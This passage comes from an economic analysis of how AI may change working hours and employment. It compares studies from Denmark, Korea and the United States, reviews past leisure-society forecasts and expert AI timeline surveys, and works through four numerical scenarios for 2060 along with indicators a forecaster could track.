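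Where AI helps workers more than it replaces them, according to the language model's classification, pay was about 17 per cent higher and hours about 8 per cent longer for the same difference in rank. If the longer hours were a response to the higher pay, *v* would be about −0.5 instead of the 0.2 that fits the historical record. A simpler explanation is that different kinds of people take these jobs. For example, people who like working may choose exposed occupations.

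The estimate for 2023 is too large to be plausible. If the share of workers using ChatGPT that year was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupations, each of those extra users would have had to work 12.5 hours a week longer to produce an average rise of 3.75 hours. The 1.15-hour estimate is more believable, though AI may not account for all of it.

### Why the studies disagree

The Danish study provides the best test because it links people's answers about AI to their employers' monthly records of pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Users earned 4 to 9 per cent more than non-users, but they had already done so before the release. Two years after the release, the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent on earnings or recorded hours.

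Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings, even among people who said AI saved them more than an hour a day. Their method can detect changes, since it showed that users had become more likely to switch occupation. People may also overestimate the time AI saves them, and Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2025 experiment with experienced programmers that suggests they do.

| Study | Comparison | Measure of time | Change in working time |
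|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and Oh, Korea | Workers' own estimates of the effect of AI | Active work, without breaks | Down 3.8% for recent users, 1.4% for all workers |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark | Users and non-users in the same occupation | Hours in employers' records | No effect above 2% either way |
| Jiang and colleagues, United States | Occupations more and less exposed to AI | One-day diaries, including work at home | Up 1.15 to 3.75 hours a week |
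| Ranganathan and Ye, one American company | None | Observation and interviews | Busier workers, no figures |

Much of the disagreement comes from the third column. If a Korean clerk rests at her desk for an extra half hour, her employer's records would show no change. An engineer who sends prompts after dinner would report more work in a diary, but her employer would probably not record it. Workers could therefore rest more during the day, work more in the evening and be paid for the same hours as before.

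If AI had lengthened the working week in exposed occupations by as much as the American diaries suggest, the 11 Danish occupations should have gained a larger share of the country's recorded hours, but their share stayed at about 20 per cent. The records could miss some unpaid evening work, but probably not several hours a week.

### Fewer jobs instead of shorter weeks

At the company in the Berkeley study, employees absorbed work that might once have justified hiring another person. If many companies do this, fewer people will have jobs, and hours per adult will fall even though those still employed work as long as before. That drop would not be a gain in leisure, because it would come from people lacking work.

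Recent American figures fit this pattern. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo helped to found after serving as commerce secretary, estimates that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report says the missing workers have not been laid off: "They're not being hired in the first place."

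The shortfall of 1.5 million jobs is about 4.5 per cent of the 33.4 million white-collar jobs that the old trend predicts. If employers had shared the same work among 33.4 million people, a 40-hour week would have become 38.2 hours. If the missing jobs were full-time, the lost work averages about 13 minutes a week for each of roughly 270 million American adults. A forecaster who watched only the national average would miss a loss this small, and the loss is smaller still if some of the people who did not get office jobs found other work.

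Much of the harm seems to fall on young people. In the year to June 2026, entry-level jobs' share of advertised vacancies was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the wider economy. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that some recent graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as tough as in a major recession.

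#### How much of this is due to AI

The November report lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the fall in white-collar employment to late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared. It adds that output in these industries kept growing, which is consistent with automation, but also with firms doing without staff they had never needed.

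Researchers who study particular occupations disagree too. According to a review by Brookings, an American research institute, a 2025 study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell more in occupations more exposed to AI. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag, using a government household survey, found that unemployment rose less in exposed occupations. *Looking for the Ladder*, a 2026 paper by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began falling before ChatGPT's release, and that the timing fits rising interest rates better than it fits the arrival of AI. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose in the more exposed occupations, with little or no effect on unemployment.

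These results can all be true, because an occupation's unemployment rate may not include graduates who never got a first job in it. Brookings also warns against trusting companies' own explanations, since a chief executive would rather credit AI for a hiring freeze than admit to overhiring.

In Denmark, young people's employment also fell in several of the exposed occupations, but no faster in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than in others. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that the workplaces encouraging chatbot use could account for at most 0.14 points of the 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of jobs.

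This is strong evidence that using chatbots had not cut many Danish jobs by the end of 2024. It is weaker evidence about AI's total effect, because firms may stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not they use it yet. The comparison would miss this if both groups of firms did it. The Danish records also end almost two years before the American report, so the two do not contradict each other. White-collar hiring in the United States is clearly weak, but nobody has established how much of this is due to AI.

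### What early effects imply for later decades

The productivity gains so far are too small to show how people would respond to large ones. If Korean users produce the same output in 3.8 per cent less time, their output per hour has risen by about 4 per cent. If their hourly pay rose by as much and *v* were 0.2, they would choose to shorten a 40-hour week by about 18 minutes. The Danish study rules out only changes of more than about 48 minutes, so its finding of no change in hours is not evidence against the income effect.

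Pay did not rise by nearly that much either. In the Danish survey, 97.7 per cent of chatbot users said AI had not affected their earnings. This result is more useful to a forecaster because it shows that higher productivity does not quickly raise wages even in Denmark, where most of the workers in the study negotiate their pay every year.

Pay and hours may change later. Firms took years to reorganise around earlier technologies, and Humlum and Vestergaard think firms may be at the same stage with AI. The concentration of the Korean time savings suggests that a worker who saves time on one task still has to do the others, so hours could change little until AI can do most of a job.

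Projections from the Korean figure can give almost any answer, depending on the growth rate assumed. If the 1.4 per cent saving built up evenly between ChatGPT's release and mid-2025, it grew by about 0.56 percentage points a year. Cutting a 40-hour week by 0.56 per cent a year would bring it to about 35 hours in 2050, but this assumes that AI improves no faster than it has so far. If the saving instead doubled every two years, it would reach 90 per cent of working time by 2037.

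The tools in these studies also mostly help people do their jobs. In the American patent data, the language model classed 77 per cent of matches between patents and occupations as helping workers and 19 per cent as replacing them. No study of people using chatbots shows how workers would respond to machines that could do whole jobs.

The evidence on how employers adjust is more useful for a forecast. Employers have mostly kept the working week the same length, and any cut in work seems more likely to come through reduced hiring than through shorter weeks. Before assuming that AI will bring leisure, a forecaster should check the employment rate of people in their twenties, because a shortage of jobs would probably show up there first.

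## Combining the steps into scenarios

Since Keynes, many forecasters have tried to combine growth, working hours and incomes into one forecast. Most expected far more free time than people got, and their mistakes show which step needs the most checking.

### Forecasts of a leisure society

In 1962 the US government's Outdoor Recreation Resources Review Commission reported that the working week had fallen from 60 hours or more in 1900 to 40 by 1960, and that many people believed it might be as short as 30 by 2000 (quoted in Veal, 2009, *The Elusive Leisure Society*). With *v* at 0.2, people would choose to cut a 40-hour week to 30 only after wages had risen about 4.2-fold, which takes 40 years of growth at 3.7 per cent. At 2 per cent growth, they would have reached about 34 hours by 2000. The forecast overestimated how much hours would respond to growth because it extended an unusually steep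 fall.

The sociologist Max Kaplan went further in 1975 and projected a 20-hour week by 2000. He noted that the American working week had shrunk from about 70 hours to 37 in a century, and he assumed that computers would speed this up. He rightly called the projection oversimplified. Wages would have had to grow by about 13 per cent a year for people to choose a 20-hour week themselves.

A 1960s magazine article on futurists, quoted by Earthbound Report (2009), made a different mistake. It predicted that by 2000 everyone in the United States would in effect be independently wealthy, and that even families in which nobody worked would receive 30,000 to 40,000 dollars a year in 1966 prices, or roughly 230,000 to 300,000 in 2017 prices. Average American income after tax reached 52,095 dollars a head in 2024, or about 208,000 for a family of four, so the article overestimated growth, but not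 absurdly. It was badly wrong about who would gain, because a family without work gets far less than the average.

Other forecasters misjudged what people would need. The blog The Roots of Progress collects examples from the 1930s, including Buckminster Fuller's calculation that four million Americans working 364 hours a year could meet the country's survival needs. Even if Fuller was right, people wanted more than survival. Fortune's *The leisure revolution that never came* (2014) looks back at predictions from 1970 of a three-day, 24-hour week, when the actual average was 34 hours. It points to spending on health care, which rose from 4.6 per cent of American output in 1960 to 16.4 per cent in 2011, and to college costs, which have risen fivefold since 1985. Families had to earn more to buy things they considered necessary.

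Politicians did not say who would shorten the working week. When Vice-President Richard Nixon predicted a four-day week in 1956, the union leader Walter Reuther asked the government for a programme of laws to bring it about. Nixon replied that "mere artificial legislation" would not do it, according to Naked Capitalism's *Why You Can’t Have a Shorter Workweek* (2017). President Eisenhower backed Nixon, saying that nobody could bring about more leisure simply by announcing it. The US overtime threshold is still 40 hours a week.

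Some writers remembered as prophets of leisure were more careful. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener observed in *The Year 2000* (1967) that Americans had taken very little of their postwar productivity growth as leisure. The French sociologist Joffre Dumazedier, the writer most often linked with the idea of a leisure society, put a question mark in the title of his 1962 book, but the English translation dropped it. The sceptics made mistakes too. Sebastian de Grazia argued in 1962 that the gains in free time since the 1850s were largely a myth, though later data show a large fall in working hours.

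According to a text that Wailes reproduces on a personal website, the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated in 2000 that daily work had nearly halved between 1880 and 1995, and projected that by about 2040 paid work would take less than a quarter of people's discretionary time. In the 2025 American diaries, people averaged 3.0 hours of market work a day and 5.2 hours of leisure and sports. If discretionary time means only those two, work takes 37 per cent of it and would have to fall by about a third in 15 years to reach a quarter. If it also includes meals, washing and dressing, work takes 28 per cent and would have to fall by only a tenth. At the long-run rate of decline of 0.46 per cent a year, hours would fall by about 7 per cent. Fogel will probably turn out to have overestimated how much working hours would fall in response to economic growth, but by how much depends on what counts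 as discretionary time.

### What experts expect now

Surveys give very different dates for full automation depending on the wording. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2047. When they asked the same about every occupation, which they called full automation of labour, the median was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that these dates were 13 and 48 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. It attributes the later date partly to the time businesses take to adopt machines. But the questions were about what would be feasible, not what firms would adopt, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording.

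In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a narrower question, about artificial general intelligence. It defined this as a commercial system that beats top-tenth professionals at 90 per cent or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying these gives about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and a little over 50 per cent by 2060. Such a system could still fall short of full automation, because the definition leaves out physical work and allows machines that cost more than people.

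These dates may well be too late. The median expert in the institute's earlier survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one batch of the problems soon after the survey closed.

#### Participation, but not hours

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with proven records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked for forecasts both overall and assuming each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists gave this scenario an average probability of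 14 per cent.

The main question about work concerned the labour force participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 per cent in January 2025. The median economist expected it to be 58.3 per cent in 2050, or 55.0 per cent if AI progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in the rapid case, about 10 million jobs, to AI and most of the rest to ageing. The economists' median low estimate for 2050 in the rapid case was 45.5 per cent and their median high estimate was 61.0 per cent, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. One forecaster's central estimate was zero.

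Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that economists also expected unemployment to rise from 4 to 6 per cent in the rapid case. Together, the two forecasts imply that the share of adults with a job would fall from about 60 to 52 per cent.

Karger and colleagues ran the best current survey, but they did not ask about working hours. Someone who works one hour a week counts as employed, so a country could move everyone to a 15-hour week without changing its participation rate. The survey therefore provides little evidence about whether the 15-hour week Keynes predicted is likely.

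#### When "no change" means "don't know"

Chandar's *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* describes a Wall Street Journal panel on whether AI would cause net job losses. Five economists expected losses, two expected growth and eight expected no change. Chandar thinks the eight probably meant that the change would be very small or was very uncertain. An economist who sees equal chances of labor force participation rising or falling by ten percentage points might answer "no change" despite being sure that participation will change a lot.

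Medians hide uncertainty in the same way. A 14 per cent chance of rapid progress can hardly move a median, however much rapid progress would matter. Although the economists' central forecasts are moderate, there is considerable alarm in the profession. In July 2026 hundreds of economists called for immediate action on AI's effects on the economy, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

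### Four scenarios for 2060

The rich country in the table starts in 2026 with an average week of 36 hours, 60 per cent of adults in work, and earnings that make up 60 per cent of output. With these numbers, average pay per worker equals output per adult. Productivity here means what the country could produce per adult if people kept working their 2026 hours, because output per hour of human work means little once machines can produce without people. Unearned income counts only what a typical adult receives each week beyond the small amount she has now, and is divided by her hourly wage.

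| | 2026 | Usual growth | Fast growth, rising wages | Full automation, concentrated ownership | Full automation, shared income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity (2026 = 1) | 1 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 | 10 |
| Hourly wage (2026 = 1) | 1 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unearned income, in hours of pay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 144 |
| Weekly hours per worker | 36 | 31 | 26 | 41 | 13 |
| Adults with a job | 60% | 56% | 52% | 40% | 30% |
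| Weekly hours per adult | 22 | 18 | 13 | 17 | 4 |
| Typical worker's spending (2026 = 1) | 1 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Is the time off chosen? | | Mostly | Mostly | No | Yes |

The growth rates are 2 per cent a year in the first scenario, 5 per cent in the second and 7 per cent in the last two. The economists in Karger's survey gave a range of 1 to 7 per cent for growth in total output in the late 2040s after rapid AI progress. The halved wage lies between Korinek and Suh's 64 per cent fall and the rising wages that Restrepo considers possible. The wage is the same in both automation scenarios, so the differences between them come from who receives the income.

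The employment row is the least certain. The first two figures come from economists' forecasts for slow and rapid progress. The 40 per cent figure is a guess, based on the idea that minimum wages and employers' habits would keep many people from finding jobs at half today's pay. The 30 per cent figure comes from assuming that about half of workers would stop working, as roughly half of the biggest lottery winners in Massachusetts did.

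#### The arithmetic

Under usual growth, 34 years at 2 per cent multiply the wage by 1.02^34, or 1.96. With *v* at 0.2,

hours per worker = 36 × 1.96^(−0.2) = 31.5

hours per adult = 31.5 × 0.56 = 17.6

With concentrated ownership, the typical worker's only income is her wage, which has halved. The same formula gives 36 × 0.5^(−0.2), or 41.4 hours. She works longer and spends 57 per cent as much as in 2026.

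With shared income, the government pays a fifth of output to all adults equally. Output is ten times its 2026 level, so each adult receives 0.2 × 10, or twice the average pay of 2026. That was 72 hours of work at the old wage, and it is 144 hours at the new one. Putting unearned income into the MaCurdy condition, with *s* at 1.75 and *e* at 0.5, gives

*h*² × (*h* + *T*/*w*)^1.75 = 36^3.75 × *g*^(−0.75)

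where *g* is the wage relative to 2026. With *T*/*w* at 144 and *g* at 0.5, both sides come to about 1.2 million when *h* is 12.9. This is the week of someone who keeps a job. The formula never lets anyone stop working, so the employment rate has to come from separate evidence.

A forecast of hours per adult alone would not distinguish usual growth from full automation with concentrated ownership, because the figures are almost the same, at 18 and 17. In the first case, a typical worker has a shorter week and spends 70 per cent more than in 2026. In the second, workers are poorer and most other people have no wage.

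The concentrated scenario may not last. One economist in the survey argued that no American government could survive unemployment above 15 to 20 per cent, and so expected income to be separated from employment in some form. If that is right, some of the probability given to the concentrated scenario should go to the shared one, though years of hardship could come first.

### Which assumption matters most

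The next table starts from the shared scenario, where someone with a job works 13 hours a week, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Changed value | Weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output paid to all adults | 20% | 0% | 41 |
| | | 40% | 7 |
| Response to income | MaCurdy, *s* = 1.75 and *e* = 0.5 | Weaker, fitted to the Texas and Illinois trial | 23 |
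| | | Stronger, the logarithmic formula | 0 |
| Productivity in 2060 | 10 times 2026 | 5 times | 20 |
| | | 20 times | 7 |
| Hourly wage | Half of 2026 | A fifth | 9 |
| | | Double | 19 |

The share of output that reaches everyone changes the result most, by 34 hours. Halving productivity has the same effect as halving the share, because the payment depends only on the product of the two, but the share matters more because it could easily be zero.

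In the fast-growth scenario, too, the length of the working week depends most on who gains. The 26-hour week becomes 30 hours if *v* is 0.11, and 31 if growth is only 2 per cent. If productivity grows as fast as the scenario assumes but wages rise by only 0.3 per cent a year, the rate at which American median family income grew after 1973, the week is 35 hours.

Changing one assumption at a time misses how they interact. For example, halving the wage lengthens the week from 36 hours to 41 without a payment, but shortens it from 16 hours to 13 with a payment of twice the old average pay. Wossnig varies many assumptions together and estimates how much each contributes to the spread of results. The paper reports which policies do better under which conditions, without giving a single forecast.

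The outcome also depends on the country. In Wossnig's simulation of a country that imports its AI, the foreign-owned share of capital rises from about 70 per cent towards 100 if licence fees grow to a quarter of output or more. That would make it much harder for the government to pay a fifth of output to its residents.

### Attaching probabilities

Forecasters can judge a few questions in order more easily than they can guess the chance of each scenario directly. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of full automation by 2060. She puts the chance of widely shared income at 40 per cent if it happens, and the chance of fast growth with rising wages at 30 per cent if it doesn't. These estimates give 12 per cent for shared automation, 18 for concentrated automation, 21 for fast growth and 49 for usual growth. She should publish these as about one, two, two and five chances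 in ten, because the evidence is not good enough to separate 18 from 21 per cent.

She should also show how much the answer depends on her judgement by giving a range instead of just 12 per cent. If full automation could reasonably be 10 to 60 per cent likely, and sharing 20 to 60 per cent, the shared scenario is 2 to 36 per cent likely.

Weighted by these odds, the scenarios average about 15 hours of market work per adult. That average is a poor substitute for the scenarios themselves, because a country with that figure could be comfortable or desperate.

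A forecaster can also check that her scenario forecasts are consistent with her overall forecast. The economists in Karger's survey gave slow progress a probability of 38.6 per cent, moderate progress 47.4 and rapid progress 14.0. Their median forecasts of participation in 2050 under these scenarios were 59.2, 57.0 and 55.0 per cent. Weighted by the probabilities, these medians average 57.6 per cent, close to the overall forecast of 58.3. The medians need not average exactly to the overall forecast, but a large gap would have suggested that the economists had ignored their own scenarios.

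In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin state their forecasts openly. Before discussing Restrepo's paper, Benzell put a 70 per cent chance on average real wages worldwide being higher 100 years after artificial general intelligence arrives than they are today, and Fradkin put it at about 80 per cent. After working through the paper, Benzell moved to 71 per cent. These numbers are guesses, but each comes with a measure, a date and a condition, and listeners can see that the paper hardly changed Benzell's mind.

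### Figures to watch

A new figure should change a forecaster's odds only to the extent that it is more likely in one scenario than in another. Suppose she thinks a labour share of 45 per cent in 2035 is three times as likely if the country is heading for full automation as if it is not. If she then observes that share, her odds of 30 to 70 become 90 to 70, so the chance of full automation rises from 30 to 56 per cent. The labour share doesn't help her judge whether ownership will be concentrated, so she needs other figures for that.

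| Figure, for the United States | Recent reading | Reading that would shift weight |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share of business output | 52.8% in mid-2026 | 45% by 2035, about twice the pace of decline since 2000, favours full automation |
| Typical hourly pay and productivity | Pay up about 33% since 1979, productivity about 90% | Both growing above 3% a year for five years favours fast growth; pay falling while productivity speeds up favours full automation |
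| Participation of people aged 25 to 54 | Roughly flat for 25 years | A lasting fall of five points favours full automation |
| Care and service jobs as a share of the labour force | 46% | A rise towards 57% suggests that people still do the bottleneck tasks; a fall suggests that machines are taking those too |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% in 2023 | 80% favours concentrated ownership; below 63%, the 1985 level, favours shared income |
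| Annual hours of full-time workers | Falling slowly | A fall above 0.5% a year, with employment and annual pay steady, favours chosen leisure |

The thresholds are judgements, so the forecaster should write hers down before she sees the figures. Labour force participation among people aged 25 to 54 is more useful than the overall rate, because retirement hardly affects it. Wealth data can miss shared income, since a government could pay generous benefits without changing who owns wealth, so she should also track the median household's income from dividends and transfers. A recession can lower pay and participation for several years, so one bad year should not change the odds much.

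### Common errors in published forecasts

Forecasts of mass unemployment often assume that everyone with a job will keep working the same hours. *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang* (Baker, 2026) criticizes Bill Gates's prediction that AI would take people's jobs for making this assumption. The objection is strong in the fast-growth scenario, where the working week falls to 26 hours, but much weaker under full automation, because a shorter week doesn't help a worker whose job a machine can do more cheaply.

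Many forecasts leave out the measure or the date. Chandar, who predicted net job losses on the newspaper's panel, interpreted the question as being about participation among people of prime working age over perhaps 50 years. Other panellists may have had total jobs in 2030 in mind. Chandar expects participation to fall mainly because people will be rich enough not to need a job, but a reader could easily mistake this forecast for a prediction of mass unemployment.

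Publishers also misreport what a survey asked. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute first reported one result as the probability that AI progress would be rapid by 2030. Panellists had instead estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, and their average answer was 23 per cent. Someone certain that progress will be slow could give almost the same answer if they expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed this out.

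Polls about what people want are an equally weak basis for a forecast. A 1992 Economic Policy Institute paper cited a survey in which 48 per cent of Americans earning only $20,000 a year said they would give up a day's pay each week for an extra day off. If they had all done so, the average working week would have fallen sharply, but it has stayed at about 39 hours in the main household survey.
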